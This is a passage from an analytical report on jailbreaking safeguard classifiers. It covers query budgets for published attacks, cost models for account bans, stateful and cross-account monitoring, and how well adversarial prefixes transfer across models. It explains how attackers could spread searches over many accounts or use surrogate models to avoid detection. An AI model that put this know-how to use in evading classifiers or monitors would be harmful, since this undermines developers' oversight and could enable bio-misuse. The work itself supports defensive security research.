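where a and b depend on the model. Putting in the two results for Claude gives b ≈ 0.28, and with that value a 95% success rate would take about three million versions per request. The team checked its forecasts only up to 10,000 versions, so this is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that "how many queries does the attack need?" has no answer until somebody fixes a success rate.

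PAIR (Chao and colleagues, 2023) uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target answers it. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested PAIR, Best-of-N and nine other attacks on five models, with the same limit of 100 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 60.8% of requests, using 47.8 queries on average, and Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3%, using 42.5.

The following table sets these counts beside AISI's.

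| Attack | Feedback | Target | Universal result? | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | Block or allow | Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | About 660,000 queries for the whole search |
| The same attack | Block or allow | GPT-5's input classifier | Yes | About 800,000 queries for the whole search |
| The same attack | Block or allow | Prompted GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 25,000–30,000 queries per search |
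| Universal suffix, Hayase and colleagues (history) | Scores | OpenAI's moderation tool | Yes | Up to 64,000 queries for the whole search, in 2,000 requests |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, run by Hayase and colleagues (history) | Gradients and scores | Open-weight models | Not in this test | Up to 256,000 evaluations per target sentence, on the researchers' own computers |
| Random search, Andriushchenko and colleagues (history) | Scores for the model's next token | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and open-weight models | No, a separate search for each request | Up to 10,000 steps per attempt, up to ten attempts per request |
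| Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues (history) | Text of the reply | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | No | Up to 10,000 queries per request |
| PAIR, a 2023 method run by He and colleagues | Text of the reply | GPT-4o and four open-weight models | No | Average of 47.8 queries per request, with a limit of 100 |

### Twenty queries and 660,000 queries

The title of Chao and colleagues' paper on PAIR describes jailbreaks "in twenty queries". That figure and AISI's 660,000 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that AISI's attack was very inefficient or that safeguards have improved enormously.

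Even the query count for PAIR depends on what is counted. In tests by He and colleagues, PAIR averaged 47.8 queries per request, with each request that never succeeded counted as 100. These failures made up 39.2% of requests and contributed 39.2 queries to the average. The remaining 8.6 came from the 60.8% of requests that succeeded, or about 14 queries per success. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) gives a figure for PAIR of 35.3 queries per successful jailbreak, including calls to the model that does the rewriting.

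PAIR's queries also get an answer to only one request, whereas the 660,000 queries produce a reusable string. The moderation-tool experiments allow single-use and reusable attacks to be compared on the same target with the same kind of feedback. When Hayase and colleagues made a separate suffix for each text, about 91% of texts got past the tool within 320 queries each. The universal suffix took up to 64,000 queries, 200 times that limit. It would start to save queries after about 200 texts, or somewhat more, since many of the single-text searches finished early.

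Most of the remaining difference comes from the target. He and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 with at most 20 queries per request, while AISI's search needed 800,000 queries against the classifier on the same model. But He and colleagues used general collections of harmful requests, and AISI attacked a classifier that screens for biological misuse. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of OpenAI's system only checks whether a conversation is about biology. On most other subjects, an attacker faces little more than the model's refusal training.

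PAIR and similar methods also learn from the text of the model's reply, which the attacker doesn't get when a classifier blocks the request.

The published figures for PAIR don't show that anybody can jailbreak a single biology question behind Anthropic's classifiers in 20 queries, and the thousands of hours that people spent on these classifiers suggest that it is usually much harder. Dividing 660,000 by 20 therefore doesn't show that a universal prefix saves queries only after 33,000 requests.

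### Newer models and classifiers

AISI's counts describe systems that have since changed. AISI tested Anthropic's classifiers on 27 November 2025, and four days later Anthropic began trying out the newest design on live traffic. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences aimed at this attack. A new search would probably need more queries, but the increase can't be estimated from the old counts.

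The 2026 counts for newer models concern single requests. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), an attack on Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded on 14% of requests with a limit of 5 queries and on 31% with a limit of 40. The same attack averaged 84.4% against five open-weight models with a limit of 10. Claude Haiku 5.5 is clearly harder to jailbreak than those models, even for requests unrelated to biology. But raising the limit from 5 to 40 more than doubled the attack's success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5, and all these limits are far below the number of queries AISI's program could send in a minute.

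## How flags and account bans add to the cost

AISI spent $330 on queries against Anthropic's classifiers. That figure excludes the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be the larger expense for an ordinary attacker. A search that learns from blocked requests has to trigger the classifier, and the developer can record each flag against the account that caused it.

### The price of lost accounts

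Let Q be the number of queries in a search, c the price of a query, A the number of accounts the attacker loses and a the price of a new one. Then

total cost = Qc + Aa.

If the classifier flags a share f of the Q queries and the developer bans an account after b flags, the search uses up A = fQ/b accounts.

Suppose the classifier flags half of 660,000 queries, the developer bans an account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $5. The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts, which cost $16,500, or 50 times the $330 spent on queries. The flag rate, ban threshold and account price are invented, and the result depends most on the threshold.

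| Flags before a ban | Accounts lost | Cost at $5 an account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $165,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $16,500 |
| 1,000 | 330 | $1,650 |
| 10,000 | 33 | $165 |

Accounts cost more than queries when b is less than af/c, which is 5,000 flags at these prices. The flag rate matters less. Raising it from 50% to 90% would increase the cost of accounts from $16,500 to $29,700, and raising it to 100% would only double the original cost.

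The real flag rates and ban thresholds are not public. AISI reports that its search caused many flags but doesn't say how many, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many flags lead to a ban. The example therefore shows how the cost behaves, but its $16,500 figure is made up and is not an estimate of what a universal prefix costs.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. In the example, each account lasts 200 queries, so the attacker needs 3,300 accounts. To finish in 48 hours, they would need a new one every 52 seconds. If each account takes someone five minutes to open, opening them all takes 275 hours of work.

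AISI faced none of this, because it spent months developing the attack, and then ran it, on accounts exempt from bans. On standard accounts, repeated flags would likely lead to a ban, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. An attacker repeating the development work on standard accounts would lose some of them before developing a working search, and the formula leaves out those losses.

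A developer could make searches very expensive by banning accounts after one or two flags, but it would also ban innocent users. The newest system described by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If those flags were spread evenly across ordinary users, someone who sent 1,000 queries a month would have a 39% chance of at least one flag each month. In practice, some users get more flags than others. A biologist whose work resembles the forbidden subjects might have 5% of 1,000 monthly queries blocked, and would reach 100 flags in two months. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A developer can't distinguish this biologist from an attacker by counting flags, so it needs to look at what the blocked requests have in common.

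### Counting flagged queries separately

Researchers who attacked image classifiers used to compare their methods by total queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this measure is incomplete for systems that screen out harmful content, and proposed

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. The account formula is a special case of this. If a ban comes after b flags, each flag uses up 1/b of an account and so costs the attacker a/b. In the example above that is five cents, or a hundred times the price of a query.

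Debenedetti and colleagues then measured the share of queries that get flagged in existing label-only attacks. On a standard image classifier, it ranged from about 50% for HopSkipJumpAttack to 84% for the Boundary Attack, so the example's figure of one half is at the low end of this range. A share near one half also makes sense in theory, because a yes-or-no answer carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. A prefix search could have a larger share flagged, because most of its early candidates fail.

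Counting accounts instead of queries can change which attack looks less expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues tested two versions of an attack on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. A version modified to trigger fewer flags needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. The detector did not ban accounts, so they applied a rule from Meta, which stops an account from posting for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the modified one 12, despite sending 38% more queries.

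Avoiding flags can also cost far more than it saves. In another of their attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by about a third, but unflagged queries rose about 1,400-fold. At the prices in the example, a similar change would save roughly $5,900 in accounts and add about $234,000 in queries. They conclude that such a trade saves money only when a flagged query costs around a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. These results are all for images and don't show what trades are possible in a search for text prefixes.

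Debenedetti and colleagues also stopped each attack at 1,000 flagged queries per image, because they considered a higher limit unrealistic against any system that monitors its users. A search that caused 330,000 flags would reach 330 times that limit, although it would produce a reusable prefix rather than one altered image.

### Batch-level monitoring

Batch-level monitoring means looking for patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. A developer can combine the number and timing of an account's flags with the similarity of its blocked requests. It can also look for network addresses, payment details or wording shared across accounts. AISI recommends this approach because better classifiers alone may not stop its attack. A finished prefix gets past the classifier by definition, but the search for one produces many blocked requests that this monitoring can detect.

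Those failures look unusual for two reasons. A search tries small variations of a string on the same few questions, so thousands of blocked requests share most of their text. It also causes far more flags than ordinary use. At the 0.05% rate on live traffic, it would take 660 million ordinary queries to produce the same 330,000 flags. Spreading the search over 3,300 accounts would still leave each account looking abnormal, with 100 flags in 200 queries, compared with 0.1 for an average user and 10 for the biologist.

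The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where it is called stateful detection because the detector stores earlier queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that keeps each user's recent images in compressed form. It compares every new image with the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and averages the distances. A very small average suggests the user is submitting slight variations of one picture, as label-only attacks do. The service then cancels the account, so the number of detections gives the number of accounts an attacker needs.

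The detector needs 50 stored images for a comparison and clears its history after each detection. It caught existing attacks almost as early as this allowed, about once every 51 queries. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of 325,200 queries to alter one image and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288.

If a text detector could match that pace, a search of 660,000 queries would use up about 12,900 accounts, or $64,700 at $5 each. That total wouldn't depend on the flag rate, because the detector counts similar queries whether or not the classifier blocks them. But Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested their detector only on small images and left other kinds of data to future work.

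They also tried to defeat their own detector. The most effective of these attacks succeeded on 76% of images but still triggered 97 detections on average. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that later attacks weakened several such detectors, including the original. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that one of these newer attacks could beat only by adding a lot of visible noise to the image, so the alteration was no longer subtle. This result is less reassuring for text, because a universal prefix can look like gibberish and still be useful to an attacker.

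Detectors of this kind can't detect a search that an attacker runs on a surrogate model, so the protection they provide depends partly on how poorly the resulting prefixes transfer to the target model.

### What monitoring costs the developer

Attackers are so rare that a monitor's false alarms can easily outnumber its real detections. Suppose one account in a million is running a search, and a monitor catches every search but also flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. It then flags about 1,000 innocent accounts for each attacker. If a person spends ten minutes on each case, that adds up to about 167 hours of review per attacker.

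Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector to raise false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary images and warned that a real service might need a lower rate. Lowering the rate means missing more attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

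On text services, similarity between requests is by itself only weak evidence of a prefix search. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints may send thousands of requests built from one template, and these are as similar to each other as the queries in a prefix search. Similar requests that the classifier keeps blocking as dangerous biology are much stronger evidence, because the complaint-sorting company would send almost none.

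Storing users' query history costs a service little. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that compressed records of a user sending 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most $0.14 a month to store. Privacy is a harder problem, because keeping a longer history improves detection at the expense of users' privacy. They estimated that with 100 hours of history, an attacker trying to avoid detection on a single account would need over a year to alter one image. A shorter history would reduce that time proportionally. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 is a compromise between detection and privacy.

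AISI's recommendations also take considerable effort, because they require a security team and not just a one-time purchase of a better classifier. The paper suggests borrowing from ordinary cybersecurity by doing some analysis in real time and some afterwards, using several sources of data, and combining simple rules with behavioural analysis. It also suggests accepting that individual interactions will sometimes get through.

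### Account enforcement in 2026

The best public evidence of how many accounts a determined organisation can obtain concerns a different kind of misuse, distillation, in which a developer trains its own models on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

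The 3,300 accounts in the worked example are about a seventh of that number, so a well-funded group could evidently get them, though a lone attacker might not be able to. Monitoring across accounts can also be slow, since the campaigns' accounts had sent 16 million exchanges by the time of the announcement. But distillation is probably harder to spot than a prefix search, because requests for help with reasoning or code are individually harmless and the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each. A prefix search against a biology classifier would cause flags from the start.

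Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies partly through network addresses, request metadata and reports from other firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. In response, it introduced tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts and stricter verification for account types it considers high-risk, such as educational and research. The formula assumes that each account lasts until its own flags reach the threshold, so it underestimates the attacker's cost when a developer can detect coordinated accounts. A developer who connects one banned account to 50 others can close them all before the attacker has used them.

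Identity checks raise the price of an account. Anthropic now asks some users for a physical government photo ID and a selfie, and the verification company Persona holds the images on its behalf. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* adds that Anthropic may still ban a verified account for repeated policy violations. If every account needed this check and cost an attacker $100, again an invented price, the 3,300 accounts would cost $330,000.

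But the check doesn't apply to everyone. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* points out that Anthropic hasn't said what share of users will face the check, and that the company's wording suggests particular signals trigger it. The effect on the average price of an account is therefore unknown. Privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people, which makes it harder to introduce a check for every user.

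OpenAI has published less about accounts. What it has said about higher-risk accounts on Astra gives no basis for estimating A or a.

### Making the search itself longer

Developers can also raise Q by changing how the classifier judges each interaction. A larger Q increases both terms of the formula, because more queries cost more and also cause more flags. If a change quadrupled Q, the total in the worked example would rise from $16,830 to $67,320.

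AISI's paper lists three such changes that Anthropic explored after reproducing the attack: classifiers that read a model's internal activations, training on prefixes the attack has found, and serving one of two classifiers at random. The paper describes these findings as preliminary and gives no figures, so they indicate what might help but not how much.

The idea of reading internal activations is the basis of the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. As the main model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers, φ, that represents the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into an estimated probability of harm:

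p = σ(w · φ + b),

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since the main model computes φ anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

In Anthropic's system, the probe also contributes to the final decision on suspicious exchanges, which is based on 55% of the probe's raw score plus 45% of the score from a larger classifier that reads the text. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, their scores agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers did, and the combination let fewer attacks through than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. A prefix that evades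 only the probe or only the larger classifier may therefore still fail.

Anthropic's early results suggest that probes resist AISI's attack better than classifiers that read text. One plausible reason is that the main model has to represent a question's subject to answer it, so a prefix that hid the subject from the probe might also spoil the answer. A prefix that confuses a separate text classifier leaves the main model free to respond. This explanation is a conjecture, and the tests on human attacks don't settle it because they used a fixed set of exchanges rather than an automated search that could adapt to the probe.

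Training a classifier on prefixes that the attack has found may help it detect new ones of the same kind, not just the known strings. This makes monitoring more valuable, because a developer who catches a search in progress can use the logged prefixes as training data.

Randomly choosing between two similarly trained classifiers for each query may help a developer even if each classifier is vulnerable on its own. Suppose a change to a prefix raises its pass rate by two percentage points against one classifier and does nothing against the other. An attacker who can't tell which classifier answered sees an average improvement of one point. Confirming that takes about 39,200 queries per candidate, compared with 9,800 for a two-point improvement. For its attack, AISI assumed that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, and it did not study highly random classifiers.

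Random serving does less to stop someone who already has a prefix. A prefix that beats only one of the two classifiers gets through half the time, so it has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three independent attempts. If similar training has left both classifiers with the same weakness, a single prefix may beat both, in which case the random choice makes no difference.

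## How often prefixes work on other models

An attacker can avoid account monitoring by searching for a prefix on a surrogate model, but this helps only if the prefix transfers to the target model. To measure transfer, researchers optimise a prefix on one or more source models, attach it unchanged to a set of harmful requests, and count how many of the requests a different model answers.

Published transfer rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Almost all come from strings meant to overcome a main model's refusal training, and most of those strings are suffixes. No known public study tests whether a prefix that beats one leading developer's safeguard classifier also beats another's. The existing studies are therefore only indirect evidence about well-defended models.

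### The 2023 results

The idea that one string could work on many companies' models comes mainly from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced greedy coordinate gradient. The team optimised strings on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco using 25 harmful requests, then tried the strings on other models with 388 new requests. On several open models, the best of three strings succeeded almost every time. Results on commercial models varied much more.

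| Target model | Developer | No attack | One string | Three strings joined together | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | 0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The results for a single string are the best guide to how a universal prefix performs, because all five models received the same short text. GPT-3.5 answered nearly half of the 388 requests, while Claude 2 answered seven. Claude 1 answered about 20 times as many as Claude 2, so a string's success could differ greatly even between two models from the same developer.

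Zou and colleagues made that string using two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. They also made two strings using the Vicuna models alone. With the better of these, GPT-4 answered 34.5% of requests, but Claude 1 answered only 2.6%. Adding Guanaco to the search may have caused the increase to 37.6% on Claude 1, though with so few strings, luck could account for some of it.

Joining three strings into one made the attack more effective against GPT-3.5 but less effective against PaLM 2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the combined string and responded with a question about its meaning.

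The last column counts a request as answered if any of four strings worked, so it overstates what a single prefix can do. It also suggests that the strings mostly succeeded on the same requests. Three of the four had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% on GPT-4. If their successes were independent, the share of requests on which at least one of them worked would be

1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758 ≈ 0.65.

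All four together reached only 46.9%, so some requests were apparently hard whichever string came with them.

The PaLM 2 figures look too high for a different reason. The team drew eight answers from PaLM 2 for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, but drew only one answer per prompt from the OpenAI and Anthropic models. If every request had the same chance q of success in each answer, a 36.1% success rate over eight answers would mean 1 − (1 − q)⁸ = 0.361, or q ≈ 5.4%. Requests differ, so the average success rate for a single answer could lie between 5.4% and 36.1%.

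These 2023 rates don't indicate how well the same strings would work today. All five targets are several generations old, and the tests predate Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Zou and colleagues also sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, which gave those companies a chance to train against the strings. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out that companies may have patched their models without announcing it. A later failure on a commercial model could therefore come from a patch or from poor transfer, and an outsider can't tell which.

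### Weak average transfer between open models

Meade and colleagues avoided the problem of silent patches by focusing on 13 open models. They ran greedy coordinate gradient on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models as the 2023 study, making three strings for each. For every target, they reported how much the three strings raised the attack success rate, on average, compared with the bare requests. A separate model, Llama-Guard, judged whether the answers were harmful.

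Strings from two of the three combinations had some success on MPT-7B, and strings made only on Vicuna models had some success on Guanaco-7B. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β. All three had gone through preference training for safety, in which a developer uses comparisons between answers to teach a model which ones people prefer. MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and OpenChat-3.5-7B had no such training, but the strings also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, so preference training doesn't account for every failure.

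Each average comes from 75 attempts, with three strings each tried on 25 requests. If the true success rate were 4%, 75 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.047), so an average of zero makes a transfer rate much above 4% unlikely. Attempts that share a string or a request aren't independent, so the real upper limit is higher.

Meade and colleagues also found no consistent transfer when they used the preference-trained models as sources. Strings didn't transfer in either direction between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, a larger model of the same family.

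Part of this failure occurred on the models the strings were optimised on. Strings that the team optimised directly on Llama2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, or about three answers in 75. Two of the three strings optimised on both Llama2 models got no harmful answers from either. Results from strings that don't work on their source models are weak evidence about how well working strings transfer.

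Universality across requests was much stronger than transfer across models. On models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, most strings also worked on new harmful requests from five domains. The word "universal" in the 2024 title refers to success across models, not requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), the journal version of the same study, drops that word and describes the transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

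### Average strings and the best string

The findings of Meade and colleagues don't contradict the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they don't deny that transferable strings exist. They asked whether most searches produce a good string and whether a string works on most other models, whereas Zou and colleagues mostly reported the best of a few strings or the combined success of several.

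An attacker needs only one string that works on one target. Let t be the share of strings made on a surrogate that also work on the target, and k the number of queries it takes to test each string there. The attacker has to make 1/t strings on average, so the target receives

k/t queries.

If k is ten and t is one in a hundred, the total is 1,000 queries, compared with 660,000 for AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the effort shifts from queries to computing. Meade and colleagues let each search run for up to 24 hours, so finding a hundred strings could take 2,400 hours.

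A low average transfer rate could therefore still help an attacker. But these values of k and t are only illustrative. The value of t is not known for any commercial safeguard classifier, and it could be far too small for this approach to work.

The way researchers pick strings may also make transfer look weaker than it can be. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled strings throughout a search and found that the string with the best score on the attack's own objective didn't draw out the most harmful answers. Both transfer studies picked strings by that kind of score. Zou and colleagues saw success on other models rise during the first half of a search, then start to fall while the score was still improving slightly.

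Lenient grading, by contrast, makes transfer look stronger. Many early studies counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Zhou and colleagues give examples of useless answers that pass this test, such as one that repeats the request over and over. The 2023 study counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. AISI used a much stricter standard, scoring answers against a list of technical details, so its 25.5% average score on Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't comparable to the 2023 study's 47.4% on GPT-3.5.

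### Claims of better transfer

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Meade and colleagues. It argues that strings found by greedy coordinate gradient are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search uses one model and one harmful request. Its proposed attack looks for strings that make refusal less likely as well as agreement more likely. *Don't Say No*, by Zhou and colleagues, takes the same approach and also reports transfer to black-box models.

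The disagreement is partly about which strings to count. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* illustrates its claim with the best string, while Meade and colleagues averaged over good and bad ones. AISI cites the work for the narrower point that a string optimised on one question often works on others. AISI found the same in its own experiments, but success on new questions does not show whether a string will work on another developer's model.

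By late 2025 researchers still described the evidence differently. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls transfer surprising but empirically well established, and says that the field has no rigorous account of when it happens. Zico Kolter worked on both this paper and the 2023 study. The paper's description and "poor and inconsistent" would both be fair if many strings transfer to at least one other model but nobody can reliably predict which string will work on which model.

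*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argued that transfer was a pressing question because no black-box method could produce universal jailbreaks that worked on large frontier models. An attacker could instead optimise a string on a capable open model, such as gpt-oss, Llama or Gemma, and reuse it on a proprietary one. AISI undermined the first claim when its automated search beat commercial classifiers directly, so transfer now matters mainly as a way to save queries and avoid being flagged.

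The source model still makes a difference in more recent tests. *Snare* (2026) tried suffixes from three open models on other open and closed models, and the suffixes made on Llama-3-8B transferred best to models with different architectures.

*Snare* also reports that suffixes that worked well on a base model never worked on a version of the same model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. This happened in all three model families, and suffixes made on the adapted versions almost never worked on the base models. The adapters implement the paper's own defence, so an ordinary model update might not have the same effect. But the result shows that a developer can train a model so that even a surrogate with nearly all the same weights is useless for finding suffixes that work on it.

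### Image jailbreaks

If a model accepts images as well as text, an attacker can optimise the pixels of an image instead of a string. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a large study that searched for a single image that would work for many requests on many models. The team found broad transfer very hard to achieve.

Transfer partly succeeded when two models started from identical weights and one had just received more training or extra data. It failed when one model's developers had combined the image and text components in one stage of training and the other's had used two. These pairs were much more alike than two companies' commercial models are likely to be.

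*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims that its method, UltraBreak, produces images that work across both requests and models. It attributes earlier failures to images that fitted the source model too closely. If the claim holds up, the 2024 result was due more to the methods of the time than to a property of the models. Any negative transfer result has this weakness, because it covers only the strings or images that somebody tried.

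Neither image study is a close guide to how well text prefixes transfer. The 2024 paper contrasts its result with earlier work that found transfer easier on text-only models.

### Readable prompts

The optimised strings in the text studies look like gibberish. Readable prompts, such as role-play scripts, rely on their meaning, and a person can write them without a search program. Their transfer rate therefore needs separate evidence.

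In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone without expertise could use public jailbreaks. They tested 70 of them on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, using a program that learns by trial which jailbreak works best on a given model. In the best case, the program succeeded on an average of 97% of harmful requests across the 15 models.

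The program did so well partly because the best jailbreak differs from model to model. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the program raised the success rate by around 40% over the jailbreaks that worked best on average across all models.

Shukla and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also borrow a starting choice from published evaluations such as their own. That would be a selection from a list of existing prompts, so its success wouldn't show that a newly optimised string transfers. (Their term "transfer attack" means applying the learned choice to new requests on the same model.)

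Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 requests in the training set would take 632,520 queries, almost as many as AISI's search. Trying one jailbreak per request takes 9,036. An attacker who ran these queries on a surrogate model would send none of them to the target, but the results would help only if the same jailbreaks also worked on the target.

The team left commercial models out of the main experiments because of cost, though it describes a small successful case study on xAI's Grok. The 97% figure therefore applies to models that anyone can download and run without a safeguard classifier.

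A researcher's self-published report from September 2026 covers commercial services too. The researcher combined published techniques into one prompt and sent it unchanged to 23 models from seven providers. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. With extended reasoning switched off or at its minimum, 17 of 21 models gave at least one answer that an automated grader rated as fully harmful. Several open-weight models complied almost every time.

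Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered every request, while three newer Claude models answered none. As in 2023, success on one model didn't guarantee success on others from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests without the jailbreak, mostly with publicly documented information. Adding the jailbreak reduced that to none, so a jailbreak can evidently also make a model more cautious.

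The author took two to three hours to get the prompt working reliably on a single model. That was far less effort than AISI's search, but the prompt never worked on some of the best-defended systems. The results are weaker evidence than those of a reviewed study because they come from a single run graded by another language model, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the author has kept the prompt private. The author began telling developers about the jailbreak in September 2025, so fixes may explain some of the failures.

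### Transfer between deployed classifiers

AISI's attack would work on another company's system only if both the optimised prefix and the readable jailbreak used with it transferred. If the readable jailbreak worked on 90% of requests there and the prefix on 10%, the whole attack could succeed on at most 10%.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, AISI doesn't report whether a prefix found on one company's system works on the other's. It ran separate searches for the two companies' systems, so its results show that the method works on both, but not whether the same prefix would.

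The paper uses the word "transfer" to mean success on questions that the search hadn't used. In its last figure, prefixes found using harder questions, measured by the number of queries needed, tended to work on more new questions. This pattern concerns universality on one system, and it is tentative because the experiment used only five starting questions.

Anthropic's preliminary finding is that randomly serving one of two classifiers it trained similarly adds protection. This wouldn't help if the two always made the same decisions, so some prefixes probably beat only one of them. Classifiers from different developers presumably have less in common, but Anthropic gives no figures for its finding, which doesn't measure transfer directly.

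AISI also says it knows of no attack relying on a surrogate model that has produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against either company's classifiers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most such attacks were aimed at main models, not classifiers. AISI adds that in image research, attacks that rely only on transfer have had limited success in making a classifier assign one particular wrong label. This comparison is imperfect because an image classifier may have a thousand labels, while a safeguard classifier makes a yes-or-no decision with only one possible wrong answer.

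The missing test would be cheap for anyone who already has a working prefix. Estimating a transfer rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 requests.

The researchers would need one set of questions that both companies prohibit, since AISI used different questions for each system. They would also need to record whether the classifier or the main model stopped each request, because they could otherwise mistake a failure of the readable jailbreak for poor transfer of the prefix. AISI has withheld its attack strings, so for now only AISI and the companies that have reproduced the attack can run the test.

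## Why a prefix fitted to one model fails on another

A search for a universal prefix selects text that gets past one particular system. Some of that text's effect may come from weaknesses that many models share. The rest depends on details of that system, such as its exact weights, how it splits text into tokens or its developer's rules about harm, and doesn't carry over to a model that lacks them.

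Like the transfer rates, most of the evidence on these differences comes from suffixes aimed at the refusal training of small open models.

### Overfitting to the source model

A universal prefix has to work on many requests, so the search can't tailor it to any one of them, but it can still tailor the prefix to the one model that receives them all. Statisticians call this overfitting, meaning that a solution fits the cases used to find it so closely that it fails on new ones.

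A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Give each candidate string a score on the source model of s + q, where s reflects weaknesses that the source and target share and q reflects quirks of the source. On the target, the string scores s + q′, where q′ is just as variable as q but unrelated to it. If all three are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, a string that scores x on the source has an expected score on the target of

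x · σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_q²),

where σ_s² and σ_q² are the variances of s and q.

Suppose string scores have a total variance of 1, three quarters of which comes from each model's quirks, and a string needs a score of 3 to get past either model. A string that scores 4 on the source has an expected score of only 1 on the target and about a 2% chance of reaching 3 there. A random string has a 0.13% chance, so even a badly overfitted string is a better starting point than a random one.

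In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that a string's success on other models began to fall while its score on the source model was still improving. Under the simple model, success on the target would rise more slowly but not fall. The late steps of their search may therefore have made the string rely more on quirks of the source model and less on weaknesses the models share.

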